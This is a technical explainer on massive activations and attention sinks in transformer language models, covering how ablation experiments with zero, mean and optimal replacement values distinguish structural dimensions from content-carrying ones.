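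After normalization, the large coordinate can't exceed 64, the square root of 4,096. Raising it from 2,500 to 5,000 before normalization leaves the result at 64 and halves the others to about 0.006, so extra size soon stops mattering to the blocks that read it. This fits one of Sun and colleagues' training runs. Without weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, the largest value rose from 3,818 to 12,275, while the share of heads with an attention sink fell from 46% to 34%.

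Large coordinates shared by different tokens push their cosine similarity towards 1, making their vectors nearly the same. In LLaMA2-7B, the vectors of spiking tokens pointed in varied directions before the block that writes the spike and had cosines close to 1 after it. In Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues found that first-token vectors from prompts on unrelated tasks stayed closely aligned after layer 7.

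Learned weights change these numbers, sometimes by a lot. The lowest weight that Qiu and colleagues reported for a residual sink was 0.006. If all the other weights were 1 and the large coordinate had that weight, it would shrink from 64 to 0.38. The whole vector would have a length of about 0.9, compared with 64 for an ordinary token.

### From a constant vector to an attention sink

An attention head computes a key by multiplying the normalised vector by a weight matrix. When one or two coordinates make up nearly the whole vector, the key is a nearly fixed combination of one or two columns of that matrix. The head therefore gets almost the same key for every text, and training can adjust the queries to match it. Sun and colleagues call massive activations "implicit parameters" because they let the model store a constant that the architecture has no explicit place for.

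A modest advantage in score is enough to attract most of the attention. Suppose a head at the thousandth token gives the first token a score of 10 and the other 999 tokens a score of 0. The first token's weight is

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + 999} \approx 0.96$$

If another token matches the query well and scores 12, it takes 88% of the weight and the sink's share drops to 12%. The head therefore attends mostly to the sink unless another token is a strong match. Whether a head behaves this way depends on its queries. Sun and colleagues found that in heads without a sink, the queries were about as close to ordinary keys as to the sink key. A head also needs enough dimensions to separate the sink key from the others. When they increased head size from 8 to 128 dimensions, the share of heads with a sink rose from 4% to 46%.

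Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, found that sink tokens in LLaMA2-7B-Chat had far longer residual stream vectors than average but much shorter keys and values. So a sink token's key gets high attention scores because its direction aligns with the queries, despite its short length.

The sink token's value vector is close to zero. In the example, it receives 96% of the weight and the other 999 tokens share the remaining 4%, so the head adds very little to the residual stream. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an approximate "no-op", an instruction that does nothing. The paper also reports that the strength of the sink varied between prompts, mostly in the middle and last layers. This is consistent with a constant sink key, because the queries matched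 against it depend on the text.

The sink's small contribution to a head's output may still matter. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's value vectors point slightly away from those of other tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2, while the other tokens' value vectors have a cosine of about +0.2 with one another. Because those other vectors point in partly similar directions, many tiny attention weights on them add up, and the sink's value vector partly cancels the sum. A head's output is therefore smallest when the sink gets most of the attention but not all of it. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the first token's value vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30, perplexity rose steadily.

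They conclude that sinks actively suppress information. The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because the sink's value vector is also nearly the same for every text. Later layers may depend on that constant, so removing it could hurt the model's performance even if it cancelled nothing. Either way, the dimension is structural, since the model needs a fixed contribution from it.

### How the value leaves, and sinks that start late

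In LLaMA2-7B, the MLP of layer 31, the second to last layer, cancels the spike. Its weights have the same quadratic form as those of the layer 2 block that wrote the spike. The model probably removes the spike because of the final normalisation. If the spike were still there, the unembedding matrix would receive nearly the same vector whichever token came first, and the model could hardly use that token to predict the second one. The small coordinates survive in the residual stream throughout, since RMSNorm shrinks them only in the copy that each block reads. Once the spike is gone, normalisation no longer shrinks them.

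The gap between tokens narrows differently in other models. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report that the first token's vector often keeps much of its length in the last layers while the other tokens' vectors grow, until the ratio of their lengths falls from over 1,000 to below 10. They measured whole vectors, while Sun and colleagues measured the largest coordinates, so the two accounts may be compatible. In Gemma 7B, every token starts with a long vector, and the imbalance arises because all the vectors except the first token's shrink. Shi and colleagues also saw massive activations return at the first token in the last two layers of the models they studied, but they offer no mechanism.

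Some sinks form only after the early layers. In DeepSeek-14B, Wong and colleagues found tokens far into the text, such as those at positions 1,120 and 2,768, that looked ordinary until layer 22. There an MLP block lengthened their vectors and aligned them with the BOS token's vector, and the tokens became sinks. Such secondary sinks last between 2 and 22 layers and appear about where the first token's sink is weakest. They occurred in several Qwen families but not in CodeLlama or Llama-3.1. They form mostly on tokens with little meaning, but which tokens become sinks depends on the text, so a fixed list of positions would miss them.

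### What happens when researchers break the chain

The evidence for the steps so far comes largely from reading weights and activations. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested them by intervening in LLaMA3-8B, where they deleted what the first layer's MLP adds to the BOS token and then let the computation continue. The BOS token's vector is normally at least a hundred times longer than the other tokens' vectors, but after the deletion its length stayed within a factor of two of theirs. In the untouched model, 85% to 100% of the heads in the affected layers gave the BOS token at least 30% of their attention on average. After the deletion, no head at any depth gave it that much.

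They also measured how many directions the model's vectors occupy. Stack the tokens' vectors as the rows of a matrix with singular values $\sigma_j$, and let $p_j$ be the share of the total squared length that lies along the $j$-th direction:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}$$

This entropy is zero if all the vectors lie along one line. In the middle layers of LLaMA3-8B, it normally drops to 0.02 bits, but deleting the MLP's contribution kept it between 0.4 and 0.5 bits.

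Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that the change in entropy follows from algebra. The largest share $p_1$ is at least the first token's share of the total squared length. If that token's vector is 100 times longer than each of 99 others, its share is $10{,}000/10{,}099$, or 99%, regardless of the text. No theorem requires the sink to disappear, so its disappearance is the real finding.

The finding still concerns everything the MLP wrote at that token, in all 4,096 dimensions. A narrower test on Pythia-410M capped only the largest values in the vector. Lowering the cap generally weakened the sinks, but less predictably than it raised the entropy. Pythia-410M and Qwen2-7B also write the value in several stages, and deleting one stage had only a partial effect. In some models, sinks remained even after the entropy had recovered.

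The two results also point to different layers. Shi and colleagues report that the value emerges at layer 6 in Llama-3.1-8B, whereas deleting a write in the first layer was enough in LLaMA3-8B, a closely related model. The BOS token's vector may already be long after the first layer and then grow more sharply at a later one, but neither paper checks this.

Shi and colleagues zeroed dimensions of the first token's input to the attention blocks in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B. Zeroing the 10% with the largest magnitudes lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, from 86.7% to 29.1%. Zeroing all of them lowered accuracy about as much, to 29.7%.

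Shi and colleagues' own method zeroes the dimensions with the largest learned RMSNorm weights. With 70% of the dimensions zeroed, average accuracy over five benchmarks was 64.6%, against 64.4% without masking. They explain this as a loosening of the dominant dimensions, but the result suggests instead that the dimensions the model needs are mostly among the 30% with the smallest weights. That would match the tiny weights that Qiu and colleagues found on residual sinks, and it would mean that most of the first token's other coordinates are dispensable.

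### By-product or necessary part?

Both sides agree that a trained model breaks without its largest values, but they disagree about whether transformers need such values or only develop them because of common design choices.

Sun and colleagues make the strongest case for a by-product. They trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, changing one design choice at a time. They counted a head as having a sink if some token in the first half of a 64-token text received, on average, more than 30% of the head's attention.

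| Design | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each channel of the attention output | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Training loss only from positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

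An extra normalisation after each block limits how much the block can add to the residual stream at once. DynamicTanh squashes each coordinate separately, so a huge value in one coordinate no longer shrinks the others, which removes the benefit of producing it. In these variants the large values fell by 86% to 98%, but the sinks remained and perplexity was no worse. In the last row, the values are ten times larger than in the standard model, but there are far fewer sinks. Large values are evidently one way to build an attention sink, but a network can have either without the other.

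Attention sinks give a head somewhere to send its attention when it needs to switch off. The gate makes this unnecessary because it scales the head's output up or down according to the current token. Gates that ignored the context left the sinks largely in place. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a similar effect in Pythia-410M, where a gate weakened the sinks and cut the largest value from 17,536 to 378.

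Smaller experiments have also reduced large activations without reducing attention to sinks. In a pilot study, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* replaced the running sum of the residual stream with a weighted selection from earlier layers. The average largest value fell from 97.9 to 38.9, while the share of attention going to sinks rose from 0.183 to 0.202.

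If attention can work without the large values, they may serve a purpose during training. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) argues that they regulate gradients. A token that many later tokens attend to also receives gradients from all of them, and RMSNorm divides the gradient by the same number as the activations. In the example with 2,500, the gradient reaching the small coordinates is about 78 times weaker than it would be without the spike. The same paper tested this explanation by weakening the gradient that flows back through the value vectors, and *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that massive activations then shrank while the sinks persisted. On this account, the large values would help the training process more than the finished model's predictions.

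The argument that sink dimensions are necessary starts from the damage that ablating them does. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues add a theory of what the massive activations in these dimensions do. They propose that the early layers mix information between tokens, that massive activations then halt the mixing so the middle layers can work on a compressed representation, and that the last layers refine each token for prediction. In support, they found that simple classifiers trained on a model's activations did best at 25% to 75% of its depth, where compression is strongest. This result fits the theory but doesn't show that massive activations cause the better classification, and the models with changed normalisation predict text equally well without them.

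*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tested one by-product explanation, that models develop a stable channel because the residual stream lacks one. It gave models with 160 and 290 million parameters a second, protected stream that blocks could add to but not erase, and the unembedding read only this stream. The protected stream developed the same kind of outlier, in a fixed dimension at the first token. This counts against the idea that the lack of a stable channel causes the outliers. It is compatible with Sun and colleagues' explanation, in which normalisation makes a large value useful.

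The evidence mostly suggests that the large values are avoidable, but that a model trained with them comes to depend on them. Shi and colleagues found support for both points in Qwen3-4B. Zeroing the first token's entire attention input after fine-tuning cut average accuracy from 64.4% to 37.9%, but a model fine-tuned with that input already zeroed reached 62.2%. Its accuracy on the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K remained lower, at 14.6% against 20.3%. Sun and colleagues' comparison of designs is also limited because it relies mainly on perplexity, which could miss a weakness in long texts or reasoning.

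Their DynamicTanh model still uses the first token as a fixed reference point, and more of its heads have sinks than in the standard design, but its largest value is only 153. Some set of coordinates must serve this structural role, but a search for values in the thousands would miss it.

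## How is an ablation test run, and why do zero and the mean give different answers?

In an ablation test, a researcher runs a model twice on the same text, once unchanged and once with chosen values in the residual stream overwritten, and compares the two runs. The result depends heavily on the replacement value, and most of what the test can show about sink dimensions comes from comparing the effect of overwriting with zero to the effect of overwriting with the mean.

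### Choosing what to overwrite

The researcher has to choose a dimension, a set of tokens and a layer. For a sink dimension of LLaMA2-7B, the obvious choice is the first token at the output of layer 2, where the spike appears, because the residual stream carries an edit there to every later block. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) illustrates the stream's role in carrying values forward with a small eight-layer network that has no residual stream and was trained on images of handwritten digits. Large values also appeared in that network's first layer, but they faded over the following layers.

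Some models need more than one edit. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied models that use ordinary attention in only some layers. The others use linear attention, which takes less computation because it compresses all earlier tokens into a summary of fixed size. Where ordinary attention layers are rare, the first token's spike rises just before each one and mostly disappears after it, so a single edit would remove only one of several spikes. Su and colleagues therefore zeroed the first token's four largest coordinates at the input to every ordinary attention layer. They chose the coordinates from a run with no edits, so an edit at one layer could not change the choice at the next.

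An edit can also cover more than a few coordinates. For example, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted an MLP's whole output at the BOS token. Other edits reach fewer of the later blocks; Shi and colleagues changed only the input to the attention blocks. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) zeroed whole streams in models with several parallel residual streams. It kept the matrices that mix the streams at their values from the untouched run, so that the ablation could not also change the mixing.

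To interpret a change in the predictions, researchers usually repeat the ablation on the same number of randomly chosen dimensions as a control. When Su and colleagues zeroed four random coordinates in two of their models, performance stayed close to normal, so some edits at the first token do little harm in these models. But zeroing a typical coordinate of LLaMA2-7B changes it by only about 0.2, while zeroing the largest spike changes it by about 2,557. To test whether the size of the change causes the damage, a researcher also needs a control of equal size, such as adding 2,557 to another coordinate or doubling the spike instead of removing it.

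Su and colleagues ran something close to the second of these controls. They kept the spike at its earlier height between one ordinary attention layer and the next, instead of letting it shrink. Average accuracy on four tests of retrieving facts from text rose from 35.3% to 37.1%, whereas zeroing the spikes had lowered it to 19.4%. So a large edit to these coordinates is not harmful in itself. The comparison is inexact because the two edits differ in size and act at different layers.

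### Measuring how far the output moved

The most common measure of output divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If $P$ is the untouched model's next-token distribution and $Q$ is the ablated model's, then

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, and the ablation changes their probabilities from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The divergence is

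$$0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.3} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.2355 - 0.0811 - 0.0693 \approx 0.085$$

The order matters. With $P$ and $Q$ swapped, the result is 0.092.

KL divergence measures how much ablation changes the model's output, but the changed output may predict the next token better or worse. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. In the example, the KL divergence is 0.085 nats whichever token came next. If it was the second token, ablation improved the prediction, lowering the loss from 1.61 to 1.20. If it was the first, ablation raised the loss from 0.36 to 0.69.

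KL divergence is what the expected rise in loss would be if the untouched model's probabilities were exactly right. For the three possible outcomes, the changes in loss are +0.336, −0.405 and −0.693. Their average, weighted by the untouched model's probabilities, is +0.085, which is the KL divergence.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that KL divergence takes far less text to estimate precisely than loss does, because the untouched model provides a whole distribution at each position, while the text provides only one correct token. They also caution that the model's probabilities may be far from right. Larger models reach a loss more than 1 lower than GPT-2's, so for GPT-2 the two measures can disagree a lot. They still prefer KL divergence for explaining what a model does, because an explanation has to cover the model's mistakes too. An ablation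 that removed a source of errors would improve the loss, but KL divergence would still show that the model had changed.

Many papers report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary equal probability would have a perplexity equal to the vocabulary size, which is 32,000 for LLaMA2. This is a useful reference point for the very large values below.

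Top-token agreement is the share of positions at which both runs rank the same token first. It is easy to interpret, since the top token is what a model usually outputs, but it is coarse. The runs in the example above agree, and they would still agree if the ablation had flattened the distribution to (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), a divergence of 0.29 nats. A change from (0.36, 0.35, 0.29) to (0.35, 0.36, 0.29) counts as a disagreement, although the divergence is only 0.0003 nats.

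The choice of task can matter as much as the choice of measure. In Su and colleagues' six models, zeroing the spikes lowered average accuracy over ten benchmarks from 51.6% to 29.4%. Accuracy on PIQA, which asks short questions about everyday physical situations, fell only from 70.1% to 66.8%, while accuracy on the hardest of three tests of finding an item hidden in a long text fell from 36.9% to 4.3%. Part of this gap arises because PIQA questions have two possible answers, so a model can get about half right by guessing. Still, a researcher who tested only PIQA would have concluded that the spikes hardly matter.

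### Zero and the mean in LLaMA2

In the best-known test of this kind, Sun and colleagues (2024) edited activations at a single layer of each model, layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B and layer 4 in LLaMA2-13B, where massive activations first appear. In one condition they set the massive activations to zero, which in LLaMA2-7B meant changing at most four numbers. In the other they set them to their averages over 100 sequences from RedPajama, a public collection of training text. They measured perplexity on three sets of text (WikiText, C4 and PG-19) and average accuracy on five sets of questions.

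| Model and edit | WikiText | C4 | PG-19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, untouched | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B, zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B, mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B, untouched | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B, zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B, mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

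Three of the question sets offer two answers and two offer four, so guessing would score about 40%. Both models scored slightly below that with the massive activations set to zero. As a control, Sun and colleagues zeroed the same number of activations of about median size, and performance did not drop.

The infinite perplexities do not necessarily mean that the ablation damaged LLaMA2-7B more than the larger model. A softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so an infinite loss can only come from the limits of computer arithmetic. Owen and colleagues repeated the test on LLaMA2-7B in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* and got finite WikiText perplexities of 8,115 without the BOS token and 8,977 with it.

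We can write the value as $x = \mu + \delta$, where $\mu$ is its average and $\delta$ is its deviation on a particular text. Mean-ablation removes $\delta$ and keeps $\mu$, while zero-ablation removes both. Removing $\delta$ alone had no measurable effect, so the collapse must come from losing $\mu$, a constant that carries no information about the text the model is reading.

The zero result alone would not have shown this. The average squared change is $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$ for zero-ablation, which is the dimension's energy, and $\sigma^2$ for mean-ablation. With a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141, the average squared change is about 330 times larger for zero-ablation, so we would expect it to do more harm whatever the dimension did. The mean result is more surprising because the variation that mean-ablation removes is also large compared with an ordinary coordinate.

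The mean result also puts a rough limit on how much information about the text the model could be getting from these values. The largest rise in perplexity, from 8.57 to 8.59, is about 0.002 nats of loss per token. But perplexity averages over tokens, so better predictions on some can offset worse ones on others, as in the three-token example. A KL measurement would detect such shifts.

Comparing zero and mean ablation also doesn't establish what the constant is for. Later blocks might use the number itself, or they might depend on it only because normalisation shrinks the other coordinates in proportion. Su and colleagues tested this in their hybrid models by deleting the spikes while holding the normalisation's divisor at its original value. Performance still fell substantially, so rescaling is not the whole explanation in those models.

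### Models that tolerate zeroing

Sun and colleagues tested two closely related models. Owen and colleagues ran the same comparison on 18 models, with and without the BOS token. With the token, 17 of them had massive activations. Setting these activations to their means hardly changed perplexity in any of the 17, but the effect of setting them to zero varied greatly between models. The table gives WikiText perplexities for some of the models.

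| Model | Untouched | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 | 8.05 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |

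Zeroing raised WikiText perplexity by less than 1 in seven of the 17 models and lowered it slightly in Phi-2, from 64.40 to 64.30. Perplexity ended up between 100 and 175 in three models and in the thousands or far higher in the other six. So the claim that massive activations are indispensable holds for the LLaMA models and some others, but not for every model tested.

Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models zeroing would break. Most models with an older MLP design, which lacks the multiplication of two projections used in Llama-style models, tolerate it, but so do Phi-4 and several Gemma models, which have the newer design. Harm was somewhat more common in models where the values rise within a few early layers, stay flat and fall within a few late ones, as in LLaMA2-7B. In Falcon-2-11B the values climb in several steps through the middle layers, and zeroing raised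 perplexity only from 4.91 to 5.28. The effect may have been small because Owen and colleagues edited the values where they first appeared, so later blocks could have written much of the spike after the edit. Gemma-7B doesn't fit the pattern, since its values jump in the last layer and yet it broke more completely than any other model.

The largest perplexities in the table are far worse than guessing uniformly would give. Mistral-7B has a vocabulary of about 33,000 tokens, so uniform guessing would give a perplexity of about 33,000, but the ablated model's perplexity is 26 million. It must be putting nearly all its probability on wrong tokens. Zero ablation removes something the model needed and also pushes later layers into states that produce confident errors.

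A comparison within the Gemma family supports the same conclusion. Gemma-2-2B does better without the BOS token, when it has no massive activations and a perplexity of 57, than with the token present but its massive activations set to zero, when perplexity is 102. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the token raises perplexity to 123, while zeroing its massive activations raises it only to 7.09, so the larger model must get something from the token besides those activations.

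The result can also depend on exactly where the edit is made. In *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025) tested two places in the MLP that writes the spike. When they zeroed the large values in the MLP's output, just before the residual stream, most models collapsed. GPT-2 did not, which agrees with the result above. LLaMA2-13B's WikiText perplexity rose only from 4.36 to 4.37 when they zeroed the large values one step earlier, in the MLP's wider hidden layer.

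Raman and colleagues report that this earlier edit also removed the spikes from the residual stream, and they conclude that models can work without most of them. That seems to conflict with the perplexity of 5,729 that Sun and colleagues got when they zeroed the spikes in the same model. The results may differ because a unit inside the MLP writes to many dimensions at once. Silencing the unit removes the whole pattern, whereas zeroing the spikes leaves the smaller parts behind, in a combination that later layers did not receive in training. Nobody has shown that this is the cause, but the two results suggest that different ways of removing a spike should not be treated as the same test.

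### An average over which tokens?

Mean-ablation works only if the average comes from comparable tokens. Suppose a dimension is 2,557 at the first token of a 4,096-token text and averages zero at the other 4,095. Its mean over all positions is

$$\frac{2557}{4096} \approx 0.62$$

Replacing the first token's value with a mean of 0.62 removes the spike, changing the value by 2,556.4, compared with 2,557 for zeroing. The model then collapses under this "mean-ablation", which makes the dimension's variation look essential. But the model works normally when the replacement is the mean over first tokens only, which is about 2,557.

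Raman and colleagues made this mistake. They replaced the spikes with the mean of the entire array that contained them, which included ordinary values as well. The results were almost the same as with zero. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, WikiText perplexity rose from 5.57 to 1.12 million with the mean and 1.14 million with zero. In Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 6.52 to about 71,200 with the mean and 71,800 with zero. Their table also lists the same seven-digit perplexity for two different models, which looks like a copying error, so the exact figures may be unreliable. These results do not contradict those of Sun and colleagues, because the two groups used "mean" for different replacement values.

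Su and colleagues used a similar average to test whether the harm came specifically from setting the values to zero. In two of their models, they replaced the spiking coordinates with a channel mean. This suppressed the spikes, so ordinary tokens must have dominated the average. Retrieval accuracy fell, so the harm evidently comes from removing the large value, whether its replacement is exactly zero or just small.

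Separating spiking tokens from ordinary ones may not be enough either. The four largest values that Sun and colleagues found in one LLaMA2-7B text were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The ratio between the first two (1.69) is almost the same as that between the last two (1.68), which suggests that the first token has the larger pair and the full stop or newline has the smaller one. An average over both kinds of token would be about 1,700 in the first dimension, which is too low for the first token and about twice the value for the full stop or newline. Owen and colleagues therefore computed one mean for starting tokens and another for all later tokens with massive activations.

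Two groups may still be too few for some models. In Gemma-3-12B, massive activations also occur at ordinary words, such as "polished" and "cold". When Owen and colleagues left out the BOS token, this model's perplexity on C4 was 24.9 without ablation, 27.9 with zero ablation and 26.8 with mean ablation. Mean ablation therefore raised perplexity about 60% as much as zero ablation did. This may be because the size of the activations at those words carries information that the model uses, or because the group of later tokens mixes several fixed sizes, so that one mean fits none of them. Using a separate mean for each kind of word would help to distinguish these explanations.

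The opposite error is to average over too few examples. Li and Janson computed a separate mean for each position in a set of prompts. They noticed that only the longest prompt reached the last position, so the "mean" there was that prompt's own value and identified the prompt. They solved this by pooling the late positions. A mean has to come from enough texts that it carries no information about any one of them, and from tokens similar enough that the dimension does the same thing at each.

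### Other values to put in

Zero and the mean are the most common replacements, but a researcher could use any number. Li and Janson explain what makes one replacement better than another by distinguishing two ways an ablation can do harm. *Deletion* is the loss of the information the original value carried about the text. *Spoofing* is the harm done by the new value itself, which may make the model treat the text as a different one or put the model in a state that no text produces.

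Their example is a model that relies on a single component to tell two inputs apart. Without the component's information, the model can do no better than give each answer a probability of 0.5, for a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. If the researcher inserts the component's value from the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong answer, and the loss is infinite. Both edits remove the same information, so the difference in loss is entirely due to spoofing.

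In these terms, zeroing a sink dimension is almost entirely spoofing. The dimension's value hardly varies between texts, so zeroing it deletes little information. The harm comes from giving later layers a zero, which they never normally receive in that dimension at that token.

The loss-minimising constant, which Li and Janson call *optimal ablation*, keeps spoofing as low as possible. It is the single value $a^*$ that keeps the ablated model closest to the untouched one on average:

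$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; E_x\big[\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(M(x) \,\|\, M(x; a)\big)\big]$$

where $M(x)$ is the untouched model's prediction and $M(x; a)$ is its prediction with the component fixed at $a$. No other replacement that ignores the text can do less harm. A fixed value cannot beat the best fixed value, and a random one does as much harm as the average of the constants it might turn out to be.

Li and Janson compared replacements on all 156 attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2-small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much harm as zero-ablation, 18% as much as substituting a value from a random other prompt, and 33% as much as mean-ablation. Even mean-ablation therefore overstated the typical component's importance threefold.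 These figures are for whole components with many dimensions each, so they do not carry over to a single coordinate.

The constant has no formula, so researchers search for it. In a typical procedure, described in *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, the search starts from the mean and improves it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. It checks the result on separate data every 50 steps and stops early if there has been no improvement for 150 steps. *MIB* minimises the loss on the correct tokens, while Li and Janson minimise the divergence from the untouched model. These goals can lead to different constants, because a value that corrected one of the model's errors would reduce the loss but increase the divergence.

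For a spike like LLaMA2-7B's, searching for a better constant than the mean would probably gain little. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant if the rest of the model responds linearly to the value and the error is a squared distance. A transformer is far from linear over the range from 0 to 2,557, but the spike's exact value hardly matters near its usual height. Sun and colleagues found in 2026 that normalisation turns spiking tokens into nearly the same vector.

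If the mean is a value the dimension never takes, the *median* or the *most common value* can be used instead. For example, if a dimension is at 2,500 in half of all texts and near zero in the other half, its mean is about 1,250, which occurs in no text. The most common value would be one that does occur. Neither alternative solves the problem of mixing different kinds of token. Over all positions of a long text, the median and the most common value of a spiking dimension are both close to zero, so writing either into the first token would remove the spike.

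In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama compared four replacement values, which were zero, the mean, resampled values and the most common value, which they call the peak. In each model, they replaced the values of a random half of the neurons inside attention heads, and did not ablate the residual stream. Mistral-7B's next-token accuracy fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak values, 49.7% with means, 48.0% with zeros, and between 18% and 27% with resampled values.

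The gap between zero and the mean is small because most of these neurons have values spread evenly around zero. Their mean and most common value are therefore close to zero, so the three methods make nearly the same edit. This explains the apparent conflict with Sun and colleagues' results. Comparing zero with the mean is informative only for dimensions whose mean is far from zero. The ranking of the methods also changed between models. In RoBERTa, an older model that fills in missing words, resampling values from random tokens gave the lowest loss once 90% of the neurons had been replaced.

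A *resampled value* is the one the dimension takes on some other input. At a first token of LLaMA2-7B, it would nearly always lie within a few hundred of 2,557, and a structural dimension should tolerate that difference. In a content dimension, a resampled value inserts false information, which is called spoofing, and it usually does more harm than the mean. If researchers choose the other input deliberately to see whether the output follows it, the edit is an interchange test. Resampling did poorly in Pochinkov and colleagues' experiments partly because their inputs included random characters and random tokens, which produce unusual activations.

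The best replacement value depends on what the test is meant to measure. Optimal ablation measures how much worse a model performs when a component stops carrying information about the text. A structural dimension carries almost none, so it would score close to zero even if the model could not produce a sentence without it. Li and Janson did not zero-ablate the first position or search for a constant there, because the padding token at that position is the same in every prompt and they regard it as part of the architecture. That was reasonable for their purpose, but their rankings of components therefore leave out what those components write at the first position, which is the most common attention sink.

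### Reading the two results together

Zero ablation and mean ablation each miss something, so their results are most useful together. The table assumes that the mean comes from the right kind of token and is far from zero, and that "harm" means clearly more harm than the control ablations cause.

| Harm from zero | Harm from the mean | What it suggests | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
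| Large | None | The model needs a constant, so the dimension is structural at these tokens. Example: the sink dimensions of LLaMA2-7B. | Gains and losses on different tokens that cancel in the average loss |
| Large | Large | The model uses the variation, so the dimension carries content. If zero does much more harm, the model may need the constant too. | A mean that mixes several kinds of token. Possible example: Gemma-3-12B without the BOS token, on a small scale. |
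| None | None | The model needs neither the constant nor the variation here. Examples: OPT-6.7B and GPT-2. | Later blocks that write the value again or make up for its loss |
| None | Large | Zero is close to a normal value for these tokens and the mean is not. | A mean taken from spiking tokens and written into ordinary ones, which could create false attention sinks |

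## Why does a large change in output not show that a dimension carries meaning?

Zeroing a dimension can make a model's predictions much worse even if the dimension holds no information about the text, because the model can depend on a value that is the same for every text.

Suppose a model multiplies all its logits by $x/100$, where $x$ is a dimension that equals exactly 100 at every token of every text. Nobody could learn anything about a text from $x$. But setting $x$ to zero makes every logit zero, so each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary gets a probability of $1/V$. The KL divergence from the untouched distribution $P$ is then

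$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, \text{uniform}) = \ln V - H(P)$$

where $H(P)$ is the entropy of $P$, a measure of how uncertain the prediction was. With 32,000 tokens and an entropy of 2 nats, the divergence is about 8.4 nats. The ablated model has lost everything it knew about the next token, although none of that knowledge was in the dimension. The sink dimensions of LLaMA2-7B come close to this case, since zeroing them destroyed the model's predictions and fixing them at their means did nothing.

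Some early work defined outlier dimensions partly by the damage caused by disabling them. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) counted a dimension as an outlier only if it had unusually large parameters and disabling it did at least five times more damage to accuracy on a language-inference task. Models depend on every dimension selected this way, but some of these dimensions may hold constants. *VISIT* (2023) raised that possibility for GPT-2 medium because the neurons that feed its outlier dimensions promote general notions instead of any specific topic, so they may only add a constant bias to the residual stream.

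Neuroscientists have the same problem with lesions. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated an old games processor and removed its transistors one at a time. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games they tried, removing any one of 1,565 had no effect, and some transistors mattered to only one game. Those transistors only implement simple functions, such as addition, that the game happened to need, so it would be naive to call one of them the "Donkey Kong transistor".

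*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* (Quintana, Bounds and colleagues, 2025) uses two terms that nearly match "content" and "structural". An instructive brain region supplies information that a task uses. A permissive region supplies none, but the task fails without it, for example because it keeps another region active. Briefly silencing either kind impairs behaviour.

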